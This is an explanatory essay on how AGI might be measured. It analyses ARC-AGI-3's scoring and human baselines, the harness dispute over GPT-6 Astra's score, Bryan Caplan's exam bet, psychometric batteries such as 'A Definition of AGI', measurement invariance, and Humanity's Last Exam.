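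Another concern was that games could be won by random play. In a preview competition in summer 2025, the winning entry scored 12.58% with a small network that learned which actions would change the screen. The runner-up built a map of the screens it had reached. Both explored as widely as they could to find a win by chance. For the full release, the foundation required that a random player solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, with some leniency for opening levels. A random player beats the opening level of the game ls20 once in 355 attempts.

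The finished benchmark has 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. Another 55 are semi-private. The foundation uses them to test commercial models over the internet, which creates a small risk that they leak. It reserves the last 55 for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and use mostly different mechanics.

### Scoring a level

ARC-AGI-3 scores a system by how few actions it needs compared with people. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the AI took to complete it, the level score is

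$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

If people need 10 actions to complete a level and the AI needs 20, the AI scores (10/20)², or 25%. Without the square it would score 50%, and the foundation wanted a heavier penalty for trial and error. An AI that needed 100 actions would score 1% under this formula, but the official test stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so that run would end at 50 actions and score zero.

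Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, level 1 has a weight of 1 and level 5 has a weight of 5, out of a total of 15. An invented run shows the effect:

| Level | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 6.25% | 4 | 0.25 |
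| 5 | 10 | Not completed | 0% | 5 | 0 |

The game score is 2.5/15, or about 17%, even though the AI completed four of the five levels. The benchmark score is the average over all games. A system can therefore score low because it fails to work out the games or because it works them out slowly.

Only moves in the game count as actions, and there is no limit on how much a model may reason between them. The score measures how much a system learns from each interaction, which is close to Chollet's idea of efficiency, but it ignores the time, money and energy spent on reasoning.

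The foundation changed the scoring in April 2026, as ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains. Originally, the baseline for each level was the second-best human player, and no level could earn more than 100%. The baseline is now the median player, and a level can earn up to 115%, so one poor level no longer rules out a perfect total. A game as a whole still can't earn more than 100%. (The paper's formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132% for a level, but its text and ARC Prize's documentation give the maximum as 115%.)

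Suppose five people complete a level in 8, 10, 14, 15 and 30 actions. An AI that needs 20 would have scored (10/20)², or 25%, under the old rule, because the second-best player took 10. Under the new rule, it scores (14/20)², or 49%. ARC Prize says both changes together shift scores by only about half a percentage point on average, for people and AI alike.

### What people scored

The baseline comes from more than 450 members of the public, who played in supervised sessions in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, once each, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved. On the forum Hacker News, Chollet defended the group as more ordinary than the experts with doctorates that many benchmarks use for comparison, since many of the testers were unemployed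 or underemployed.

The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games comes from these sessions. It means that at least one person, and usually several, could solve each game, not that a typical person solves them all. In the results ARC Prize published for the 25 public games, testers fully solved the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten testers finished the easiest game, but only two of fourteen finished the game called bp35. OpenAI later estimated from the same records that the average human tester would have scored 48% under the official formula.

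The baseline for a level also excludes people who failed it. In the public game sp80, two of twelve people finished, so the slower of those two sets the baseline for the last level. The scoring rule's median player is therefore the median of those who succeeded, a higher standard than the median of everyone who tried.

The launch comparison, "humans 100%, AI below 1%", is therefore misleading. The Decoder noted at the time that the two figures were not on the same scale. Still, the people's average score of 48% was far above the model's 0.5%, even allowing for their easier games.

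### From 0.5% to 99.9%

| Version | Date | Best system | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Competition winner | About 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Top competition score | 55.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Reasoning models at launch | Below 10% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | Competition winner | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
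| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The 0.5% comes from the April version of the paper. In the figures first published in March, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%.

In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Kamradt reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The 96% figure must refer to the Provider Adapter runs, since a system that beat the baseline that often could not average 62.7%. He also reports that Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning its moves. This behavior is better evidence that Astra learned the intended rules than the score alone.

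Astra was much less efficient by other measures. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games. The foundation paid the human testers roughly $15 per game, based on about nine games attempted per session.

### Which harness measures the model?

The dispute over the harness began before Astra. In July 2026, OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the official leaderboard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the official harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of past moves with brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part too. The model therefore had to work out the game again on every turn, and in long games it lost its early discoveries.

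OpenAI built a harness that kept the model's reasoning and summarized histories that grew too long, a step it calls compaction. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argues that these settings are the fair ones because its own products use them.

ARC Prize used a plain harness to compare all models under identical conditions and to keep human ingenuity out of the result. It says in its paper that a future AGI will not need outside help tailored to a task. This objection to tailored help applies much more to harnesses that contain strategies for the games than to one that only improves the model's memory, because retaining a model's reasoning is not specific to ARC-AGI-3 or to games.

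For Astra, ARC Prize ran both. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter preserves its reasoning between turns, in a form outsiders can't read, and uses compaction. The best scores in each also come from different reasoning settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
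|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

The table also explains why OpenAI's reported score changed. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, a draft OpenAI gave to journalists listed 98.6%, while the published page listed 99.9%. ARC Prize's results show 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI had probably switched to the setting with the highest score. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, attributed changing figures in OpenAI's announcement to "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test with small changes in search of the highest score. The difference here is too small to affect any verdict.

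The sharpest criticism comes from TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which argues that the software around the model mattered more than the model's reasoning. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The article also points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures came from different harnesses.

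That last correction is right, but the headline is overstated. In OpenAI's July experiment, Sol had both retained reasoning and compaction and scored 38.3% on the easier public games. Astra had much the same help and scored over 96% on the harder semi-private ones. The two harnesses may differ in ways that neither company has described, but most of that gap must come from the model. In the Standard harness, with the same setup, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

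A tester comparing models from different companies needs the Standard harness, particularly as Live Science describes the Provider Adapter as unavailable to OpenAI's rivals. The Provider Adapter is better for finding out whether an AI system can learn these games as efficiently as people, because the human players also remembered their reasoning between moves. ARC Prize now publishes both figures, which is sensible but leaves the benchmark without a single official verdict, since only one of the two figures would meet a 90% threshold.

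### Practising for the games

The foundation wants its official scores to measure systems that nobody has specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3, just as its human testers had not heard of it beforehand. It refuses to list scores on the public games. To show how little those scores prove, it released a program that gets 100% on the games by replaying human moves.

It also tested how well specialised preparation transfers. Researchers built harnesses using three public games, and the foundation ran the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. In a variant of a game called tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, which let the model run code to search and process the record of its moves. In another game, bp35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

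The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes from this that a harness's success on games its builders have seen does not carry over to unseen ones. These two results don't support that, because neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three games the researchers had worked with, so the harness transferred to one new game and not to another. A simpler explanation for part of the difference is that bp35 may be harder, since six of twelve people finished tr87 but only two of fourteen finished bp35. The experiment does show that the model could read the grids and operate the controls, and that its score of zero on tr87 had some other cause.

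Evidence from the 2026 competition fits the foundation's wider claim somewhat better. According to ARC Prize, the team in first place at the June milestone found that hand-made tools hurt its model's performance. The entrant in third place got his best result with most of his extra machinery switched off, and found that scores on the public games didn't predict scores on the private ones. Preparing for the known games had limited value, at least in this competition.

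A developer who trains the model itself on imitation games is harder to detect. By the time of Astra's test, the public games had been available for more than five months, and three of them had appeared in the 2025 preview. A developer could have generated thousands of imitations in that time, as was possible with the grids. The foundation says it will discount gains from such targeting "to the extent possible", but it can't inspect the training data of a commercial model. No direct evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained Astra on imitation games, and the private games differ from the public ones, so such practice should help less than it did with the grids. The result is good evidence that Astra learned the private games while playing them, but it doesn't show how unfamiliar they were. This type of game will be more familiar to the next generation of models.

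### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

The foundation defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In its report on Astra, it called the result meaningful progress towards generalization but said it was not claiming that the model was AGI. Its reason was that 55 games test far less than "any skill". The games have a narrow format, they respond in the same way every time, and each has a fixed goal that the player either reaches or doesn't. Most human work, such as starting a business or raising a child, has none of these properties.

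This can look like moving the goalposts, because the foundation had used the test for years as evidence that AGI had not arrived. "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI," its team wrote at the 2025 preview, as quoted by The Decoder. When the foundation published its human results in 2026, it called the data "the receipt" for the claim that AGI did not yet exist. Semafor wrote that the new benchmark would signal when true AGI arrived. After a model closed the gap, the foundation started looking for another one.

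The foundation's position is consistent. A system that can't learn simple games that ordinary people can learn lacks a skill that AGI requires by definition, but one that can learn them may still lack other required skills. The foundation had said in advance that a saturated ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, and Chollet had written in 2024 that ARC-AGI was "not an acid test for AGI". So the charge that the foundation changed the rule after seeing the result is wrong. Still, people who read a low score as "not yet" could reasonably have assumed that a high one would mean "yes", especially since the benchmark has AGI in its name.

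The more serious problem is that the series has no set point at which a system would count as AGI. TBPN Digest (2026) summarises the plan that accompanied the launch of the games: the foundation will keep identifying large gaps between people and AI, and when it runs out of gaps to test, the field can declare AGI. The verdict therefore depends on how long the designers keep searching and how inventive they are, and it could be postponed indefinitely. The foundation looks for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). As long as people and machines have different strengths, somebody will probably be able to find such a task, even if the machines have become the more general of the two. People would likewise keep failing echolocation tests that bats find easy, despite being more general than bats.

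A stopping rule would solve this. For example, the foundation could announce that it will search for new types of task for a fixed period on a fixed budget, and that a system passes if none of them leaves it well behind a stated group of people. It has not announced such a rule. Work on a fourth version was already under way in March 2026, with a fifth planned, and after Astra's result Kamradt wrote that the foundation was exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving themselves). Such tasks would be much closer to what the games leave out, but they would be much harder to score, because they have no final screen for a program to check and no obvious number of moves to compare with a person's.

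## What does a human exam measure when a machine sits it?

Exams for people have an answer key, a pass mark and a long record of who passes, all of which open-ended tasks lack. They are also short. A driving examiner watches a learner for less than an hour before allowing them to drive for decades. Anyone who gives a human exam to a machine hopes to draw a similarly broad conclusion from as little evidence.

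### Why a short exam works for people

Examiners rely on two inferences. The first is from how well a candidate answers the questions to how well they know the rest of the syllabus. Suppose a French course teaches 5,000 words and the examiner picks 50 of them at random. A student who knows 45 probably knows about 90% of the full list, give or take eight percentage points. This is ordinary sampling, and it works as well for a machine as for a student, provided the candidate didn't find out beforehand which 50 words would be tested.

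The other inference is that someone who does well in an exam also has abilities it didn't test. An employer who sees a good grade in French assumes that the applicant can work through a dull task, remember what a colleague said last week, and notice when they have misunderstood an instruction. The employer is usually right, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do better than average on others, and because nearly everyone can remember a conversation from last week. Ernest Davis's objection to the bar exam was that this inference may fail for a machine.

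The link between scores and learning can fail even among people if something changes how they produce their answers. Sheremeta (2026), in *Economics of Everyday Life #3*, describes a study that followed 26,811 students for 30 months. Those who took up generative AI scored 18% higher on homework and finished it in 45 minutes instead of 64, but within six months their scores on closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Teachers had used homework grades because they went along with learning, which is harder to observe. The decline in exam scores was mainly among students whose homework time dropped sharply, while those who kept working about as long as classmates without AI lost very little. This suggests that the decline came from handing the work to AI, though students who choose to do that may differ in other ways.

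For people, then, a known link broke. For machines, nobody had established the link to begin with.

### Huang's list of every test

Jensen Huang set the broadest exam standard at Stanford in March 2024, when he invited his audience to list every test they could imagine and put the list in front of the computer science industry (Nellis, 2024, *Nvidia CEO says AI could pass human tests in five years*). "I'm guessing in five years time, we'll do well on every single one," he said, which would be early 2029. At the time, AI could already pass legal bar exams but still struggled with specialised medical exams such as gastroenterology.

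Huang didn't say what mark counts as doing well. No human has passed every exam, so in that respect the standard is far above ordinary human breadth. A more serious problem is that developers know in advance which exams are on the list. Chollet argues that with enough training data, they can reach a high level of skill at any test they know about. Huang's forecast could therefore come true without showing whether the system could handle something that wasn't on the list.

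Jensen Huang said AGI would come soon if it was defined as passing human tests, but might be much further away by other definitions, because scientists still disagree about how human minds work. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research hosted the talk, and its *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang* quotes him as saying that "you need to know what the definition of success is."

When Jensen Huang first said that AGI had been achieved, he was using a different definition from his 2024 exam standard. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether an AI could start a technology company and build it up to a value of $1 billion. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Huang replied that AGI had been achieved, and added that the company wouldn't have to stay that valuable. He also put the odds of 100,000 current AI agents building Nvidia at zero. These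 remarks don't show whether any system has met the exam standard.

### Six midterms and $500

Another exam-based standard is much narrower but has much better rules. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan published *AI Bet!*, which set out the terms of a wager with Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. ChatGPT had just got a D on Caplan's labour economics midterm, and he thought the excitement about AI looked like mass hysteria.

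By 30 January 2029, Caplan is to give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses. The AI gets one attempt at each, and Caplan grades it on the same scale as his students. Barnett wins $500 if it gets an A or A− on at least five of the six. If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or the grading unfair, he can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who can throw out the exam and substitute an earlier one. If Tabarrok throws out more than four exams, the bet is cancelled.

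These terms cover most of what an operational test needs, but they don't mention time limits or whether the AI may search the web. The judge also knows which answers come from the machine and stands to lose money if they are good, which is presumably why there is an appeal. Caplan can't easily fill his exams with questions designed to trip up a language model, because the exams also have to work for his students.

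The first serious evidence arrived about three months later. Caplan, in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, gave OpenAI's newly released GPT-4 a score of 73 out of 100 on the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed. An A started at 60, and only three students had done better. His marks for each question show more than the total does:

| Question | Marks |
|---|---|
| What Paul Krugman argued about job losses from productivity growth | 10/10 |
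| Whom Steven Landsburg meant by the main beneficiaries of open borders | 10/10 |
| Do power cuts reduce total demand for labour? | 6/10 |
| Do mechanics' wages rise if licensing doesn't improve their work? | 3/10 |
| Do imperfect credit markets make more education attractive? | 4/10 |
| Does a higher chance of graduating change the return on college? | 8/10 |
| What inflation does to the minimum wage | 17/20 |
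| How immigration can raise American workers' productivity | 15/20 |

GPT-4 got full marks on the two questions about what an author on the reading list had said, and 21 out of 40 on the other four short ones. The question about mechanics needs only basic supply and demand. Licensing reduces the number of mechanics while customers want repairs as much as before, so wages go up. GPT-4 answered that wages might not go up. It did fairly well on both of the long questions, which also require reasoning, and eight questions are too few to support a firm pattern, so these marks don't establish that the model was reciting economics without understanding any. A student could also get an A with these marks, but a professor would probably assume the student had a gap in revision and wouldn't wonder what else might be missing.

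Caplan first suspected that his blog post about the D was in the training data, but friends who knew the field assured him that it wasn't. He then gave GPT-4 his latest undergraduate exam, and it got an A (Caplan, 2023, *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*). Barnett, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, had graded the labour economics exam separately and also gave it an A, "but not by a huge margin".

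Caplan didn't concede, and gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. In July he again acknowledged in *Explosive Growth Bet* that Barnett "seems likely to beat me". The bet can run until January 2029. Models have improved so much since GPT-4 that it would be very surprising if Barnett lost.

The bet was about whether AI was overrated, and neither man claimed that its outcome would show anything about AGI. Adding more exams, as Huang's standard does, would extend the evidence to more subjects, but chemistry and economics midterms leave the same abilities untested, such as remembering what the examiner told the candidate days earlier.

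### A battery of separate abilities

Psychologists use psychometric batteries, which are sets of tests that each try to isolate one mental ability, such as holding a list of digits in mind, so that a strong ability can't make up for a weak one. *A Definition of AGI* uses this approach. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and it takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll.

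The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory rests on more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for explaining many test scores by a small number of underlying abilities. Suppose a thousand people take tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, mental rotation and maze-solving. People who do well on vocabulary nearly always do well on general knowledge, and people who are good at rotating shapes are usually good at mazes, but the two pairs of tests are less closely related to each other. Factor analysis would account for this with two abilities, one verbal and one visual. Because the pairs are still somewhat related, it could add a more general ability above both. The theory has the same structure, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it, and many narrow ones below those. Designers of nearly all the major individual intelligence tests have followed it, explicitly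 or otherwise, since about 2000.

*A Definition of AGI* adapts the broad abilities into ten domains and gives each a weight of 10%.

| Domain (10% each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry or calculus | 4% | 10% |
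| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around fixed flights and dates | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the main conflict in a film from last weekend | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Say which flat pattern can't fold into a cube | 0% | 4% |
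| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each domain has separately weighted parts. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth 4%, deduction and theory of mind (working out what somebody else knows or believes) are worth 2% each, and planning and adaptation are worth 1% each. GPT-5 scored 7%, missing half of induction and all of adaptation. The adaptation task is a card-sorting test in which candidates have to work out an unstated rule from being told only whether they sorted each card correctly.

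GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero, and 13 came from mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning.

The battery in *A Definition of AGI* specifies tasks but has no fixed set of questions. A grader judges whether the model can do each task by trying it out by hand and using the best tests available at the time. The model normally has to do well on a good dataset if one exists, but that isn't enough by itself. This approach is harder to train for than a published set of questions, but two careful graders can reach different totals for the same model. The paper accepts this. It appoints no official judge and leaves readers to decide whether a grader's judgment is reasonable.

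The paper acknowledges that its weights are also a choice. Weighting the ten domains equally is a defensible way to reward breadth, but some of the weights below that level are harder to defend. For example, planning counts as much as moving a mouse quickly, and common sense counts half as much as avoiding invented facts.

The 57% is the score of GPT-5, a model from August 2025, though people still quote it as if it described AI in general. In August 2026, the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Several stronger generations of models have come out since GPT-5, and their totals could be much higher. The size of any increase depends mostly on progress in the domains where GPT-5 did worst, because it already had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing.

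### How one gap disappears in a total

Consider a system with full marks in nine domains and no long-term memory storage. Its total is

$$9 \times 10\% + 1 \times 0\% = 90\%$$

*A Definition of AGI* uses this example as a warning and compares the impairment to amnesia. Such a system might write an excellent legal brief in the morning and have no memory of the case that afternoon. It would not count as AGI, since that requires a score of 100%. But people will read 90% as nearly AGI, and anyone who lowers the threshold to allow for small imperfections will also pass a system with this serious impairment.

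The total can also produce a strange ranking. A hypothetical deaf adult with full marks on every task that doesn't depend on hearing would lose 10% for auditory processing and another 2% for auditory working memory. The resulting score of 88% is two points below that of the system with amnesia, but nobody would seriously conclude that the deaf adult was further from general intelligence.

One remedy is to combine the domains so that a gap counts for more. The geometric mean, for instance, multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root:

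$$G = \left(s_1 \times s_2 \times \cdots \times s_{10}\right)^{1/10}$$

Here each $s$ is the share of a domain's marks that the system obtained. A stricter rule counts only the lowest domain. Three invented systems that have nearly the same average come out very differently:

| System | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% in every domain | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 100% in nine domains, 10% in one | 91% | 79% | 10% |
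| 100% in nine domains, 0% in one | 90% | 0% | 0% |

Both alternatives detect the amnesiac's deficit, but they also have drawbacks. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each have a zero in memory storage, so both would score zero overall, which would hide a large improvement between them. These rules are therefore better suited to giving a verdict than to tracking progress. They would also lower the deaf adult's score from 88% to zero. The test's designers must first decide, domain by domain, which abilities a general intelligence may lack, and they can't derive this from a formula. The case for treating memory as indispensable is much stronger than the case for hearing.

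### Whose memory is it?

GPT-5's zero for memory storage depends on what counts as part of the system. A developer can put weeks of conversation into a model's context, the text it can take into account at once, or give it a searchable store of old documents. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions". It argues that long contexts take a lot of computation and stop working for tasks that build up over days or weeks. It also argues that search hides the model's unreliable access to what it already knows and its lack of lasting memory of its own experiences. The paper suggests that a real remedy might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as new things happen.

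Many products in 2025 did use external notes to cover for their models' weak memory. Denying memory marks for using notes is still an awkward rule for a test, because nobody marks people down for keeping diaries in daily life. The battery also allows a similar aid in reasoning. GPT-5 took the test in its automatic mode, which lets it write out intermediate steps before it answers a hard question. Those steps help its reasoning much as notes help memory, yet the reasoning marks count as the model's own.

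The dispute has the same form as the one over the two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, and it affects up to ten points of the total. A tester could avoid it by making the memory tasks harder without restricting how the system remembers. If the workarounds break down after a few weeks, the system will fail questions about a film it was shown two months ago among hundreds of other conversations. If a system that searches stored records can answer them all as well as a person, it is hard to say what ability it lacks.

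### Google DeepMind and the median adult

In March 2026 a Google DeepMind group that included Shane Legg, co-author of the universal intelligence measure, proposed a set of tests with a firmer human comparison. According to Kahn, their paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI: A Cognitive Framework*, lists ten faculties, including perception, reasoning, memory, learning, attention and social cognition. Models would do the same unpublished tasks as a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. To count as AGI, a system would have to at least match the median person in all ten faculties.

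The two batteries overlap a good deal. Both proposals describe current models as having a jagged profile, with superhuman results in some areas and very poor ones in others. They differ in what they borrow from psychology. *A Definition of AGI* includes reading, mathematics and general knowledge, which schools teach and language models do best. Google DeepMind's list treats learning, attention and social cognition as separate abilities, while *A Definition of AGI* spreads social skills over several domains. On Kahn's account, learning from experience and understanding social situations are among models' weakest abilities, so Google DeepMind's battery would be harder to pass.

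The rule for combining results is also stricter, because a brilliant score in mathematics can't make up for a poor memory. It is stricter than the word "median" suggests. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would reach the median in all of them. They are related, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed the usual bell curve, only one adult in eleven would pass. Most of the others would fall short by a modest amount somewhere, which is very different from having no memory. A rule that tolerated small shortfalls but no large ones would better match the idea of ordinary human breadth.

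The framework was also incomplete when it appeared. Google DeepMind offered outside researchers $200,000 in prizes on the competition site Kaggle to help build tests for the five of the ten faculties where existing tests were weakest.

### When the same score means different things

A human baseline on the same tasks shows how a machine's score compares with people's, but not that the scores mean the same thing. Psychologists call having the same meaning measurement invariance, and they worry about it when they compare groups of people too. Suppose a school sets mathematics problems about cricket to English and American pupils who are equally good at mathematics. The Americans will do worse because the exam also tests knowledge of cricket, and some of them won't know what an over is.

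A common statistical version treats the score on test $j$ as

$$x_j = \tau_j + \lambda_j\,\theta + \varepsilon_j$$

where $\theta$ is the ability that the test is supposed to measure, $\lambda_j$ is how steeply the score rises with that ability, $\tau_j$ is the score of somebody at the zero point of the ability scale, and $\varepsilon_j$ is noise. Invariance requires $\tau_j$ and $\lambda_j$ to be the same in both populations. If they aren't, one score can stand for two levels of ability.

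Psychologists use vocabulary tests as an indicator of verbal reasoning. In an example with invented numbers, a person with verbal reasoning ability θ has an expected score of 50 + 10θ, so a score of 70 suggests an ability of 2, well above the average of 0. Language models have read so much that even those that reason poorly have large vocabularies, so their expected score in this example is 70 + 2θ. For a model, a score of 70 therefore suggests an ability of 0. An examiner who used the human formula would wrongly estimate the model's ability as 2.

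*A Definition of AGI* gives GPT-4 full marks for writing and zero for letters, a part that includes tasks such as naming the missing letter in "do_r". This would be bizarre in a child, because children learn their letters long before they can write a well-organised paragraph. But a language model receives text in pieces that are often several letters long, so it can write fluently without handling the letters one by one. Failing the letter task therefore seems to be very weak evidence about whether GPT-4 can read, even though it would be strong evidence that a person can't.

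Sühr and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests specifically for AI. They reasoned that test-makers calibrate human tests on people, and that nobody has shown these tests measure the same traits in a machine.

The list of domains may also be incomplete, because factor analysis works from differences between people and can't detect an ability that everybody has to the same degree. Suppose all adults could keep track of which of two conversations they were in. Everyone would get full marks on a test of this, so the scores wouldn't correlate with anything and no factor would appear, even if daily life depended on the ability. Machines may well lack some abilities of this sort, and a battery based on factor analysis has no systematic way to find the gaps.

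*A Definition of AGI* suggests a reply. It uses the theory to decide which abilities to test, then checks whether the system can do each kind of task, rather than giving it an IQ test and comparing its score with human norms. Rephrased or similar questions help catch a model that has only learned particular items. Invariance matters much less on this view, because a tester who checks whether a model can do arithmetic by giving it plenty of varied arithmetic isn't inferring a hidden trait from a few symptoms. The paper also includes common sense among the abilities to test, which partly covers what people share.

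This reply works for the narrow abilities. It is weaker for the total, because calling a system generally intelligent based on the battery is also a claim about tasks outside it. The paper states that its examples aren't exhaustive and that its knowledge tests are selective. The last step of the argument therefore depends again on inferring untested abilities from tested ones, which works for people but may not work for machines.

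Defenders could answer that machine abilities are correlated too. The paper cites Ilić and Gignac (2024) and Ren and colleagues (2024), who found that many AI capabilities correlate highly with the amount of computing used in training. Models that are better at one task do tend to be better at others. But this can happen because larger models improve at everything developers train them for, and such a correlation is a poor guide to what an individual model can do. Similarly, height correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren because older children have more of both, but being tall is not evidence that an adult has a good vocabulary.

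Researchers could test invariance directly by giving the same battery to many people and many models and checking whether the same equation fits both, but it would be hard to find enough independent models. Thirty models from one company may share most of their training text and methods, so their results would be closer to repeated measurements of a few cases than to results from thirty different people. Until someone solves this problem, a high score on a human battery is good evidence that a model can do the tasks in the battery, but weaker evidence about anything else.

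### Exams that no person sits

Another option is to write an exam for machines. The best-known example is Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025. Specialists in many academic fields wrote its roughly 2,500 questions, which have short, checkable answers. The organisers kept only questions that the leading models of the time had failed to answer.

Unlike a school or professional exam, Humanity's Last Exam has no syllabus, nobody studies for it, and there are no past candidates' results to compare scores with. The best models scored below 10% at first, mostly because the organisers had removed the questions that models could answer. By November 2025, Google was reporting 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without outside tools, a figure that predates the current generation of models. The rise shows progress on difficult academic questions, but the score doesn't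 measure how close a model is to human ability. A professor of ancient history might answer a handful of questions in their own field and almost none of the rest, so the typical expert would do far worse on the whole exam than the models do.

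## How well must a system do, and compared with whom?

A history professor who fails Humanity's Last Exam still has general intelligence, so a test of AGI shouldn't demand a score that no person could get. The test could require "human level" performance instead, but that isn't a specific score until somebody chooses which people to compare the system with, which statistic represents them (such as their median or best result) and how reliably the system has to match it.

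Suppose that on a test of translating Spanish contracts, the median score is 5 out of 100 for ordinary English-speaking adults, 60 for graduates in Spanish and 90 for professional translators. A model that averages 75 does better than the median adult and the median graduate, but worse than the median professional. If it scored 95 on three contracts and 15 on a fourth, however, many clients would prefer a graduate who always scores 60.

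### Choosing the people

It makes sense to compare a system with untrained members of the public, like those who set the baseline for ARC-AGI-3, when preparation would spoil the test. But they would set far too low a bar for translating contracts.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test battery that would compare a machine with adults who have at least a secondary education on each of ten faculties. This sample is meant to cover the wide range of human ability while including knowledge that people usually acquire through schooling and adult life. The adults would get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the machine, and testers would report the percentage of adults the machine outperforms on each faculty.

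They say a machine above the median on all ten "is likely to perform well in many real-world contexts", which is more guarded than Kahn's summary. A machine at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, but they still want further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions. They prefer the 99th percentile to the best score in the sample because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. If a tester recruits 10,000 people instead of 100, the median will hardly change, but the best score will probably rise.

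The "well-educated adult" in *A Definition of AGI* is a more demanding standard than it sounds, because a full score requires every ability in the battery. Each ability is common among well-educated people. Many graduates could solve a calculus problem, discuss the Congress of Vienna or keep a musical beat, but far fewer could do all three well, along with everything else tested.

The highest standard comes from the bet between Marcus and Brundage, where some of the ten tasks require work good enough to win a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel. Several readers objected in the comments that almost no human could do this, so success would show much more than AGI.

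### The grid in "Levels of AGI"

The Google DeepMind scale in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares machines with people who have the relevant skill. It rates how well a system performs separately from how broad its abilities are. Its examples of general systems date from 2023.

| Level | Required performance | Narrow example | General example |
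|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small online tasks for a program |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
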